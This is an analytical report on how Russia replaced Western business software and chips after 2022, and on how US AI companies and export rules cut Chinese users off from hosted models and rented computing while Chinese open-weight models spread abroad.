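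Much of the IT sector's growth came from inflation. According to official statistics used by Re: Russia, IT revenue grew by about 25 percent in 2022, while prices in the sector rose by 17.5 percent. Real growth was 4.8 percent, the lowest in twelve years. From 2020 to 2023 the sector's output rose by 94 percent in roubles but only 34 percent in volume. Real growth averaged 7.5 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with 11.9 percent in the ten years before.

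The cutoff opened as much as half of the home market to Russian firms, which could be expected to speed up their growth. The sector also lost business abroad, so its overall growth understates some of the gain at home. Kurbatova cites a newspaper report that Russian IT companies' export revenue fell by 17 percent. A similar pattern appeared in 2015, during the first push for Russian software, when revenue grew by 36 percent and prices by 22 percent. Real growth was faster in 2018, after the government had lost interest.

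Vendors did not gain equally in every type of software:

- **Operating systems.** Astra Linux, a Russian version of the open-source system Linux, has gradually become the state's preferred system for computers. Phones are harder. In 2016 officials chose Sailfish, a Finnish company's system, as the basis for a Russian one, and the company broke off ties in 2022. The state telecoms company Rostelecom is developing its own version, Aurora. The plan for phones to run a Russian system foresaw making them in China or assembling them from Chinese parts.
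- **Databases.** Sales collapsed in 2022, and state companies then had until January 2026 to switch.
- **Business software.** The main winner is 1C, whose products handle accounts, purchasing and production, as SAP's do. CNews, cited by Axenix, put the whole Russian market for such systems at about 90 billion roubles in 2024 and expected it to reach 120 billion by 2030. That is growth of only about 5 percent a year, much slower than software prices have been rising.
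- **Security software.** Kurbatova found the highest Russian share here, up to 80 percent. The lowest, 25 to 35 percent, was in mobile operating systems and process management tools.

Few customers outside Russia have tested these products. The Moscow Times describes Russian IT exports as low even to countries the government considers friendly, where Russian vendors compete with local firms and large international ones.

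### How the official figures and the surveys can both be right

Russia's public sector exceeded its 2025 targets for using domestic software, according to official figures. *Russia is stripping out foreign-made software* (Aris, 2026) reports that Russian programs made up 76.29 percent of the software at federal agencies, state corporations and majority state-owned companies, compared with a target of 74 percent. The share in regional governments was 68.72 percent, also above target.

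At about the same time, the Russian IT company Naumen surveyed more than 80 managers and found that over 70 percent of their companies still used foreign corporate software, as Tunik-Fryz (2026), in *No equivalent*, reported. Experts interviewed for Guide's *Импортозамещение — это не по любви, а по регуляторике* (2025) estimated that only about a quarter of companies' IT infrastructure was Russian. The figures look contradictory until one compares what each of them counts:

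| Source | Who is counted | What is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aris, official data | Federal agencies, state corporations, majority-owned companies | Share of software that is Russian | 76% |
| Aris, official data | Organisations in key sectors | Organisations that have moved their core systems | 51% |
| ComNews, developers' association | Organisations with critical infrastructure | Organisations that have moved | 40–45% |
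| Tunik-Fryz, Naumen survey | Over 80 managers, mostly in business | Companies that still use foreign corporate software | over 70% |
| Guide, expert estimate | Companies | Share of IT infrastructure that is Russian | about 25% |

The official 76 percent covers the part of the economy with the strictest rules, while most of Naumen's respondents came from industries such as finance, retail and transport. The official figure also measures how much of the software in use is Russian, while Naumen's measures how many companies still use foreign software. If every company in the country had replaced eight of its ten programs with Russian ones but kept its customer records and project plans in foreign programs, the official share would be 80 percent and Naumen's figure 100 percent.

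The official figures and Naumen's survey also cover different types of software. State companies had to replace operating systems, office programs and antivirus software first. Naumen excluded operating systems and asked about programs for customer records, project management, documents and internal communication, according to dev.ua's *Import substitution failed*. The official figures therefore include some of the areas where replacement has gone furthest, which Naumen's survey leaves out.

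A count of programs also doesn't show which ones a company depends on. Backup software, which keeps spare copies of a company's data, is an example. The Moscow Times' *Russia Still Relies on Western Backup Software Despite Push for Domestic IT* (2026) reports that Russian products have about half of the market by one estimate, yet around 70 percent of companies in key sectors still use foreign ones. The American company Veeam alone accounts for 32 percent of usage. Mikhail Kostsov of K2Tech, the Russian firm behind the 70 percent figure, said companies often keep the foreign product for their most critical systems and use the Russian one elsewhere.

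Some replacements are also partly or wholly foreign. Axenix warns that a Russian business system may still run on a foreign database and operating system. In surveys by the security firm K2 Cyber Security, many businesses counted a switch from Western to Chinese products as import substitution.

None of these figures is very precise. Naumen's survey had about 80 respondents, so its result could easily be off by 10 percentage points. Naumen also sells software that competes with the foreign products, and the officials who report the domestic share have targets to meet.

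The official spending figure is the least useful. The government says organisations spent over 5 trillion roubles on Russian IT products in 2025, against a planned 4.5 trillion. That is about ten times the figure Chernyshenko gave for 2022, so the definition has probably widened. In one speech, Mishustin put sales of Russian software at both 2.5 trillion and more than 5 trillion roubles.

### How much the cutoff added to the government's orders

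The domestic share in the state sector rose from 30–35 percent at the end of 2021 to about 76 percent four years later. Until then it had grown by at most 6 points a year, even assuming it was zero when the register opened in 2016. At that pace it would have reached 54 to 59 percent by the end of 2025. Taken at face value, the official figures therefore suggest that growth sped up and left the share around 20 points higher than the earlier pace would have, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same organisations.

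The vendors' departure and the new decree came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the state sector which mattered more. Private companies provide better evidence because they lost the same vendors but until recently faced far fewer orders to replace them. They have switched to Russian software much more slowly. Guide reports that state bodies switch because the rules require it, while commercial firms knowingly accept the risk of staying with foreign software. This suggests that losing the vendors was not enough to make most companies buy Russian software.

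But the government had been ordering a switch to Russian software since 2015, and state companies largely ignored the orders while Microsoft and SAP were still selling. The cutoff probably made the orders enforceable, because officials couldn't easily renew contracts with vendors that had left or get ministers to grant exceptions for them.

### Emigration, prices and missing functions

About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022, by the digital minister's count. Yet the industry's workforce grew by 4.2 percent that year, to over 1.3 million. The industry mainly lost experience. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, said most of those who left were mid-level and senior staff, while those who came back were mostly junior. The outsourcing company Luxoft moved most of its staff to Serbia, Poland and Singapore and sold what remained of its Russian business in 2023. Many specialists left because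 of the war or the draft rather than the loss of Western software, so the cutoff caused only part of the damage.

Employers competed for the specialists who stayed. The number of IT workers, counted more narrowly than in the 1.3 million figure, rose by 41 percent between mid-2021 and mid-2024, and their average pay rose by 72 percent. Output grew by 34 percent in volume over a slightly earlier three-year period, so the industry was probably paying much higher wages for no more output per worker.

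Market participants told Kommersant in March 2023 that Russian software had become 30 to 40 percent more expensive. Ilya Massukh, who runs a centre that promotes import substitution, replied that prices were rising by only 15 to 20 percent a year. At that rate, prices would rise by between a half and three quarters over three years.

Russian companies paid higher prices for products that were not equivalent to the foreign ones. The government acknowledged 800 needs in various industries that Russian developers had not met since their foreign competitors left. In K2 Cyber Security's surveys, about 75 percent of respondents had trouble when they moved to Russian software, such as missing functions and programs that didn't work together. Only 11 percent described their systems as fully integrated. Dissatisfaction was highest in the industries that had replaced the most foreign software, so at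 least some of it must have come from experience with the Russian products.

Industrial software remains a small market in Russia. Mishustin put it at about 50 billion roubles in 2025, or 2 percent of Russian software sales. A design or factory control program may have only a few dozen possible customers in the country, so each must pay a large share of the development cost. An executive at the software company SKB Kontur argued that the Russian market had always been too small to justify a complete set of domestic products. Delivery could also be slow. In 2023 an executive at the mining company Norilsk Nickel said that Russian security products met the company's requirements but could take up to 12 months to arrive.

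Companies that keep using foreign programs without the vendor's patches have to separate old systems from the rest of the network, keep extra backups and gradually move functions elsewhere. A security flaw in backup software is especially dangerous because it may let an attacker reach both the data and its backup copies.

Some of these companies are probably using software without a valid licence, and the risk of doing so in Russia is small. Ivan Kharin, who heads the Russian firm Akvis Lab, said that many companies will keep relying on foreign software as long as it goes unpunished in practice.

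### How a large company moves off SAP

Axenix interviewed unnamed large companies about their business systems and found four approaches. Some keep SAP and maintain it themselves or with Russian contractors. Russian subsidiaries of Western groups often separate their part of the group's system and run it on their own. Others move to a Russian product, usually 1C, and some write their own software.

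The companies that keep SAP often have a good reason. The system works, the benefits of replacing it are uncertain, and a failed replacement could stop production, deliveries or payments. A manufacturer that does decide to leave will typically go through steps like these:

1. It cleans up its data. Three factories may have recorded the same bolt under three different names, and the new system needs one. Axenix found that this work and the connections between programs often cause more trouble than the new system itself.
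2. It decides what belongs in the central system. Accounts, tax, payments and basic purchasing usually do. Production planning, warehouses and transport can go into separate programs.
3. It tests Russian products with its own data and its usual number of users, because a program that has every function on paper may be too slow for a company with thousands of users.
4. It moves the functions for which a good Russian product exists, perhaps starting with a warehouse. SAP still keeps the accounts, so the new warehouse program has to send every delivery back to it.
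5. It transfers the central accounts after trial runs, and has to be able to close the month's books, ship goods and pay suppliers without interruption.

Companies that try to copy every old procedure into the new system end up with a lot of expensive custom code. Huawei avoided this with MetaERP by removing old code first, but few Russian companies could put thousands of people on such a project.

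In 2023 Kalyakin, then head of the office software maker MoyOfis, estimated that replacing all of a company's IT systems takes one to two years, plus six months of testing. Many projects stop partway. In a survey by the Russian IT consultancy КОРУС Консалтинг (2026), more than 43 percent of companies had a business system that was incomplete or needed improvement. The respondents were attending a conference about 1C's product, so they were probably more committed to Russian software than most.

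For a few years, the manufacturer pays for two systems and the links between them. If it stops after the fourth step, it may still need SAP to close its books, even if it owns several Russian programs.

### Whether Western vendors could come back

In Naumen's survey, 12 percent of respondents said they expected to hold out until foreign vendors returned. A poll in early 2026 found that 56 percent of Russians wanted Western companies back in at least one industry, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Over half of Russians want Western brands to return, survey reveals* (2026), but it asked consumers, not people who buy business software.

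Rules Russia has adopted since 2022 would keep returning vendors out of much of the market. Owners of critical infrastructure must move their important systems to software from the Russian register. Under the register's conditions on ownership and revenue, a company like Microsoft could hardly qualify unless it gave Russians control of a product or most of the income from it. Returning vendors could still sell to private companies for less important systems, but members of parliament have discussed requiring domestic software there too.

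Russian developers would also resist the return of Western vendors. Vladislav Ivanov, commercial director of one developer, welcomed the November 2026 rules partly because they protect the market from foreign producers. More than 200 state-approved software projects now depend on customers who are not free to choose a Western product. To return, the vendors would need Western governments to lift the restrictions on IT services, and they would have to persuade customers that they would not leave again.

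If the Russian government readmitted Microsoft, SAP and Oracle, their first customers would probably be the companies that never stopped using their software. A company that still runs SAP could buy support and updates again within weeks, while one that has spent three years moving to 1C would have to pay for a second migration to go back.

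## Russian processors after the loss of foreign chip factories

A Russian company could keep running SAP for years after SAP left, but Russia's two main processor designers lost their manufacturer within weeks. MCST, which designs Elbrus processors, and Baikal Electronics, which designs Baikal processors, don't own chip factories. TSMC made nearly all their chips in Taiwan until early 2022. Since then, Baikal has received only small batches of its main processors. Elbrus deliveries reportedly resumed in 2026 from an unnamed country. The newest "Russian" server processor appears to be a renamed Chinese chip.

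### What stopped in 2022

Urusov (2023), in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, describes MCST and Baikal as the only Russian companies whose processors could run both personal computers and servers. Most of these chips used TSMC's 28-nanometre process. Baikal also designed a server chip, the Baikal-S, for a newer 16-nanometre process, but TSMC never mass-produced it.

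TSMC halted deliveries to Russia almost immediately after the invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022 Taiwan banned exports to Russia of chips that run faster than 25 megahertz, have more than 144 pins or process 32 bits or more at a time. These limits cover almost every modern processor. Other foundries also had reason not to supply Russia. In March 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to essentially shut down China's SMIC if it did.

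Baikal also depended on the British company Arm, which owns the architecture its processors use, the basic set of instructions a chip understands. Britain sanctioned Baikal in May 2022, so Arm could no longer sell it licences for new designs, although its old licences stayed valid. MCST owns the Elbrus architecture, so it doesn't need a licence from Arm.

Baikal had ordered more than 200,000 processors from TSMC. Its chief executive, Andrei Evdokimov, said in www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (2025) that about 60,000 arrived before spring 2022 and more than 150,000 finished or partly finished ones are still in Taiwan. Baikal has not got its money back. The company had produced only 85,000 processors since its founding in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Baikal has produced 85,000 of its CPUs since 2012*. The cutoff therefore came just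 as Baikal was about to deliver far more chips than before.

### The search for another factory

A finished chip design is tied to one foundry's rules, so moving a TSMC design to another manufacturer is, by Urusov's estimate, only slightly easier than developing a new chip.

Baikal had planned to import 10,000 Baikal-S processors in 2022 and 30,000 in 2023, but only 1,000 had arrived by November 2024, according to Exovera's *Sanctioned Russian Chipmaker Baikal Electronics May be Resurrecting with Chinese Help* (2025). Exovera suspects that SMIC made them, because the other countries with 16-nanometre factories are close US partners. This is weak evidence. The chips may instead have been left over from TSMC, since Russia's deputy industry minister said that the Baikal deliveries of late 2024 included goods that had been stuck abroad, according to TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S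 Processor Production Despite Sanctions* (2024).

The simpler Baikal-M should have been easier to move to another factory. In October 2025 Evdokimov said there were many options abroad for making chips with 28-nanometre and older processes, according to www1.ru's *Producing Baikal processors in Russia turned out to be impossible* (2025). Baikal was already taking orders for delivery that year. Within weeks he admitted that the company had not managed to start production and blamed a shortage of components, according to BB.LV's *The Production of Import-Substituted Baikal Processors Fails in Russia* (2025).

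Baikal has done better with microcontrollers, small chips that run a single device such as a sensor or a motor. It has a contract to supply 1.5 million of them for industrial equipment, where they will replace a European product, according to www1.ru's *Baikal to Supply 1.5 Million Baikal-U Chips Under 1 Billion Ruble Contract* (2026). The chips, which sell for about 670 roubles ($8) each, meet a real need but can't run a computer or a server.

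MCST seems to have found a factory. Four people in the industry told CNews in June 2026 that the company was importing two Elbrus models again after a four-year gap, from a plant in an unspecified "friendly" country. MCST originally designed both for 16 nanometres. If it kept to that process, Exovera's reasoning about factories again points to China. Electronics makers still have to adapt their devices to the chips, and nobody has published volumes. Some users need very few chips. The new Soyuz-5 rocket has an eight-core Elbrus, according to Ведомости's *«Союз-5» получил российский восьмиядерный процессор «Эльбрус»* (2026), and an old stock could supply several rockets.

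### Packaging chips in Russia

After a foundry finishes a wafer, a packaging plant cuts it into dies, mounts each die on a small board that carries its connections, and seals it under a lid. Baikal had ordered packaging from TSMC as well, according to TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate of about 50 percent*. When Baikal tried packaging processors in Russia, more than half came out defective, according to a Vedomosti report cited in Meduza's *Half the processors made by Russian computer chipmaker Baikal Electronics are reportedly defective* (2024). Vedomosti's sources blamed inadequate equipment and incompetent staff.

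The figure reflects failures in packaging rather than in chip fabrication, because no Russian factory could have made these dies. Each failure also wasted a die that Baikal could not easily reorder.

Packaging a large processor is difficult because every connection has to work. The Irtysh, a server processor sold by the Russian company Tramplin Electronics, has more than 10,000 of them. If each connection had a one in 10,000 chance of failing, only about 37 percent of the processors would work. For 99 percent to work, that chance would have to fall to one in a million. Tramplin's chief executive, Anatoly Korsakov, told ComNews in September 2026 that nobody had publicly confirmed mass packaging of such a complex processor in Russia. His company has agreed to try it with a Moscow university and a research centre, but Russia doesn't produce some of the materials.

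### What Russian chip factories can make

Russian factories make microcontrollers and specialised chips for industry and the military. Mikron, the country's leading chipmaker, uses imported machines and can produce features as small as about 90 nanometres. A modern Baikal or Elbrus processor redesigned for such a factory would be impractically large. If transistor dimensions scale with the nanometre figure in the process name, a 28-nanometre chip of 100 square millimetres would grow to about 1,000 square millimetres at 90 nanometres. A lithography machine can usually print no more than about 860 square millimetres in one exposure.

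Official targets are much more ambitious. In 2022 the digital minister hoped Russia would begin making processors by 2028, according to Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering Russian Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022). The target for 2030 was 28 nanometres in a draft government plan of 2022, and in 2023 officials spoke of 14 nanometres.

Russia's own chipmaking machines are well behind those targets:

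| Machine | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 350-nanometre lithography | Prints simple chips | Entering series production, first delivery due in December |
| 150-nanometre electron-beam writer | Draws masks, or patterns directly on the wafer | Developed |
| 130-nanometre lithography | Prints somewhat denser chips | Prototype |

Russia and Belarus built the 130-nanometre prototype together and developed their own laser for it, according to Dexter (2026), in *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*. A centre near Moscow is also due to make masks, in stages, down to 28 nanometres, but these are of little use without a machine that can print from them. Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, says the new machine is 25 years behind modern equipment and thinks volume production is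 unlikely before 2029. Even then, it would print larger features than Mikron's imported machines. The machine would protect existing production of simple chips against the loss of foreign equipment, but it wouldn't let Russia manufacture modern processors.

The chipmakers have little money to spend on anything better. Element, the largest chip group, lost nearly 3 billion roubles on revenue of almost 16 billion in the first half of 2026 (Dexter, *Крупнейший чиповый холдинг России получил почти 3 млрд рублей убытка за полгода*, 2026). Mikron pledged property and equipment against loans of 11.6 billion roubles and used most of the money to refinance old debt (CNews, *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование*, 2026). Another factory, Angstrem, is close to bankruptcy, with debts 28 times its estimated value.

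### Imports and relabelled Chinese chips

Since 2022 the Russian government has allowed "parallel imports", in which retailers bring in foreign goods without the trademark owner's permission. In mid-2023 Urusov found that processors for personal computers were still widely available, while server equipment had become much harder to get. A personal computer needs only one common chip, which any trader can carry, so it is easier to supply than a data centre, which needs many matching servers, spare parts and support.

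The state still wants American processors for some of its own systems. In November 2026, according to CNews' *Создатели решений для блокировок в Рунете ищут в пару к Intel российские процессоры Baikal-T* (2026), a subsidiary of the state telecoms company Rostelecom was looking for hardware for the systems that block websites in Russia. It wanted some machines based on Intel chips and others based on the Baikal-T, a Russian processor that is no longer in production.

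Chinese processors are the main alternative, and some have Russian names. Tramplin's 16- and 32-core Irtysh processors have exactly the same specifications as two from the Chinese designer Loongson, including clock speed, memory and power use. Tramplin registered as a company in April 2025 and showed samples eleven months later, which is far too little time to develop a processor. Tom's Hardware's *11-month old Russian outfit claims it has developed 16-core and 32-core chips* concludes that they are most likely Loongson chips with Cyrillic lettering on the lid. Tramplin says it licensed the Chinese architecture and that engineers in Russia refined it, but the matching specifications make any large change to the chip itself unlikely.

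Tramplin has applied to have the Irtysh put on the industry ministry's register of Russian products. If the ministry agrees, every Chinese die sold as an Irtysh will count toward the official domestic share. The ministry had earlier identified Loongson's chips as a national security threat, according to CNews' *Разработчик процессора «Иртыш» получил разрешение на продажу китайских серверов Loongson в России* (2026). Tramplin has since also obtained the paperwork to sell complete Loongson servers.

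Baikal's labels need the same caution. The conformity certificate for the Baikal-S lists Russia as the chip's place of origin, as Exovera points out, although no Russian factory can make the chip.

### Computing power for AI

None of these processors can replace an AI chip. By Tramplin's figures, the 32-core Irtysh can do about 1.6 trillion calculations a second, while Nvidia's H100 from 2022 does around 1,000 trillion of the less precise kind that AI models mostly use. The difference in precision explains only part of this gap.

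In 2023 Baikal set up a team to design its own AI chips. A former MCST employee estimated the cost at 2 billion roubles (then about $21 million) over three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian Baikal Electronics Set to Take on Nvidia with AI ASICs*. Huawei spent about that much on research every seven hours in 2025. Baikal was still presenting AI developments at a trade forum in September 2026. It would need a foreign foundry to manufacture any finished design.

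Russian AI developers therefore depend on Nvidia chips imported without Nvidia's consent, computing power rented abroad, or Chinese chips. Huawei can't meet demand for its chips in China, so Russian buyers are competing with Chinese companies for a limited supply.

### Why China could do more with less access

China also lost TSMC for its most important chip designer, yet Huawei was selling phones with a 7-nanometre Chinese-made processor three years later. The two countries started from very different positions:

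| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of largest chipmaker | SMIC, $3.19 billion in one quarter of 2026 | Element, about $190 million in half a year |
| Most advanced chips made at home | 7 nanometres or slightly better | About 90 nanometres |
| Best domestic lithography machine | 28 nanometres, on trial in a factory | 130 nanometres, prototype |
| Foreign machines after the cutoff | Many older types still on sale | Western sanctions restrict new machines, parts and servicing |

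Access to foreign machines was probably the most important difference between China and Russia. SMIC already had Dutch lithography machines that it could push beyond their intended use, and Chinese factories bought more of them before each new restriction. Russia had no comparable factory to equip. By 2016, US restrictions had already made it harder for the Russian chipmaker Angstrem to service its machines.

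A $21 million design project costs about $250 a chip when spread over the 85,000 processors Baikal had produced in its history, and about 50 cents a phone when spread over the 45 million phones Huawei probably shipped in 2024. Russia could not have closed that gap by spending more on subsidies, because its companies and agencies don't buy enough processors.

Russia is also short of engineers. MCST says in a company presentation that it has 340 people in research and development, and Baikal has just over 200 staff. By comparison, the Chinese memory maker YMTC once had more than 800 people working only on removing American technology from its factory. Evdokimov said Russia's senior specialists in physical chip design could be counted on two hands, and that some posts stay empty for years.

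### Delay, loss or a new supplier

Russia had never been able to manufacture modern processors, of 28 nanometres or below, before the cutoff, and there is little reason to think it would have gained that ability by now without it. The Russian chip designer Elvis was due to test prototypes of a replacement for American signal-processing chips in November 2020 but did so in March 2024, 1,204 days late, according to www1.ru (2026). That deadline passed more than a year before TSMC stopped work for Russian customers.

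Russia lost the use of a good foreign factory for its own designs. For Elbrus, this looks like a four-year delay and then a change of supplier, if the reports of new deliveries are right. The loss has lasted for Baikal, which never received most of its largest order. Its server chip has arrived only in a token quantity, and the Baikal-T has gone out of production. Baikal's plan to make 600,000 Baikal-S processors a year by 2025 was never realistic for a company of its size, but without the cutoff it would almost certainly have received the 150,000 processors now in Taiwan.

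The Irtysh only changes Russia's supplier. It gives Russian buyers a reasonably modern server processor, and Loongson, as a Chinese company, is less likely than a Taiwanese one to stop deliveries at Washington's request. But if Loongson did stop, Tramplin would have nothing to sell, and a packaging plant in Russia wouldn't help, since it would have no dies to package. Russia would be in the same position as in 2022, with designers and microcontrollers but no factory for modern processors.

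## AI models and rented computing closed to Chinese users

A company that loses access to a hosted AI model has nothing left to use, whereas one that loses its chip factory can keep using the processors it already has. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers from its models in July 2024, and Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. Chinese companies had substitutes ready within days of OpenAI's notice, and many foreign developers now use Chinese models by choice. In November 2026 the US government targeted the advanced chips that Chinese AI developers rent in data centres abroad, for which no comparable substitute exists.

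### Why a hosted model disappears at once

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers. Users send it questions and receive answers, but they never receive the model's parameters, which often number in the hundreds of billions. Companies that build products on such a model reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request carries a key that identifies the customer's account. The supplier can end the service by rejecting that key or by rejecting all requests from a certain country. Customers can't buy answers in advance because they don't yet know what they will need to ask.

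Users who have downloaded an open-weight model, by contrast, keep it after a cutoff. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. But the copy doesn't improve by itself, and it is useless without chips to run it.

Distillation is the nearest thing to stockpiling a hosted model. A developer sends the model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer keeps its own model after a cutoff. But distillation captures only what the developer asked about, and only from the version available at the time.

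### OpenAI's block in July 2024

In late June 2024, developers in China posted screenshots of a notice from OpenAI. The company had detected API traffic from a region it did not support and would block that traffic from 9 July, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* lists Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the other unsupported places.

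OpenAI offered its services in more than 160 countries but had never officially offered them in mainland China or Hong Kong, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. The Chinese government also blocked ChatGPT. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* calls the API a back door, and no government had ordered OpenAI to close it. OpenAI had banned such use before but enforced the ban lightly, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* (2024). Quite a few Chinese start-ups had built products on the API.

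The new block was also incomplete. Developers who sent their requests through servers abroad reported no immediate effect, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

Chinese AI companies competed for the developers who had lost access. Baidu offered them 50 million free tokens for its Ernie model and matched their OpenAI credits. Alibaba offered 22 million tokens. Zhipu, then a little-known start-up, offered 50 million tokens for its best model and 100 million for a cheaper one. An app that uses 1,000 tokens per question could answer 50,000 questions with 50 million tokens. A busy service would have used those up within days, so the offers mainly let developers try the models.

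A trial of another model was most of what a developer needed to switch. Moving an app means changing the address and key in its code, then checking that instructions written for OpenAI's model still get good answers from the new one. This takes much less work than replacing Huawei's business system, which took the company three years.

### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies

OpenAI blocked requests by location, so a Chinese company's office in Singapore could still connect. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies based on who owns them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the change also covers firms that reach Anthropic's models through another company's cloud service, and could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

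Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive estimated the cost to Anthropic's revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" and expected some customers to go to competitors. Some of those competitors were presumably American, so the excluded firms may have lost one good supplier but kept access to other American models.

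Intermediaries weakened both cutoffs, but a third restriction has made intermediaries less useful. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, far more aggressively, according to reporting by The Information summarised in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). Chinese researchers say the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. An individual who sends a few questions a day through a VPN is hard to tell from any other customer, but a developer collecting answers to train a model has to send vast numbers of questions, which is easier to detect.

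### Chips rented abroad

Training a new model requires thousands of advanced chips. Since 2022 Chinese companies have been unable to buy the best American ones legally, but they could rent them. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

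Chinese developers rented computing abroad on a large scale. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent secured 15,000 through a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing from data centres outside China. Parekh relays a claim that this computing was vital to training Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

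In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted to extend AI chip controls to rented computing, but the bill still needed Senate approval (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). In November the administration acted by regulation. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

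The rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres rather than the rental contract. The chip seller must find out whether a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and needs a licence if it will. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. If the data centre takes on such customers later, that change of use can also require a licence.

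The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, each more powerful than an H100, would be well above it. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.

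Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one could face restrictions on future chip purchases under the rule. The 90 days give Chinese customers time to finish training runs, much as an unexpired software licence would.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers.

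Suppliers reacted before the 90 days were up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Moonshot gave up a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Chinese companies can still rent computing below the limit, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that would be around a million chips, similar in computing power to Huawei's entire output of AI chips in 2026. The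 estimate could be quite inaccurate, because much of the evidence comes from trade statistics that mix AI servers with ordinary ones.

### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

Many Chinese developers give away the parameters of their models. In 2024, Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Moonshot moved from a mixed approach to a more open one, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

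Publishing AI models openly helps Chinese companies avoid part of the chip shortage. A Chinese company that runs its own service for foreign users needs chips to answer every question, but if it publishes the model, foreign companies can run it on their own chips. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). Much of the foreign use of Chinese AI therefore runs on American chips. The November rule doesn't stop this, because it applies to computing supplied to Chinese companies, and these customers are companies outside China. However, publishing a finished model doesn't help a company train the next one.

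Users who can choose freely have widely adopted Chinese models. In 2026, these models handled more text than any other country's on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they pick. Developers who use OpenRouter probably care more about price than most businesses do. But American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also run Chinese models for their customers, as Bresnick notes.

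Many OpenRouter customers chose Chinese AI models when they could have chosen American ones just as easily. No other Chinese or Russian replacement covered so far has done as well in open competition. HarmonyOS phones sell only in China, and the only reported outside customers for Huawei's business software are state-owned firms.

Jin and colleagues found that US patents often mention American models such as Llama and ChatGPT but almost never mention the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies mention them in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies' lawyers prefer not to disclose the use of Chinese technology. Publication delays may also explain some of the difference, since patent offices usually publish applications eighteen months after filing, and DeepSeek became well known only in January 2025.

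### Whether the cutoffs caused the growth

News reports such as RTÉ's credit the absence of American services with spurring Chinese ones. *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers* (Zhang, 2024), a column published in the state-owned China Daily on the day OpenAI's block began, predicted that the block might push Chinese companies to innovate.

The timing doesn't support a large effect. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu made their offers about two weeks before the block took effect, so their models must already have existed. The cutoff brought them customers, and perhaps useful feedback, but it didn't cause them to enter the business.

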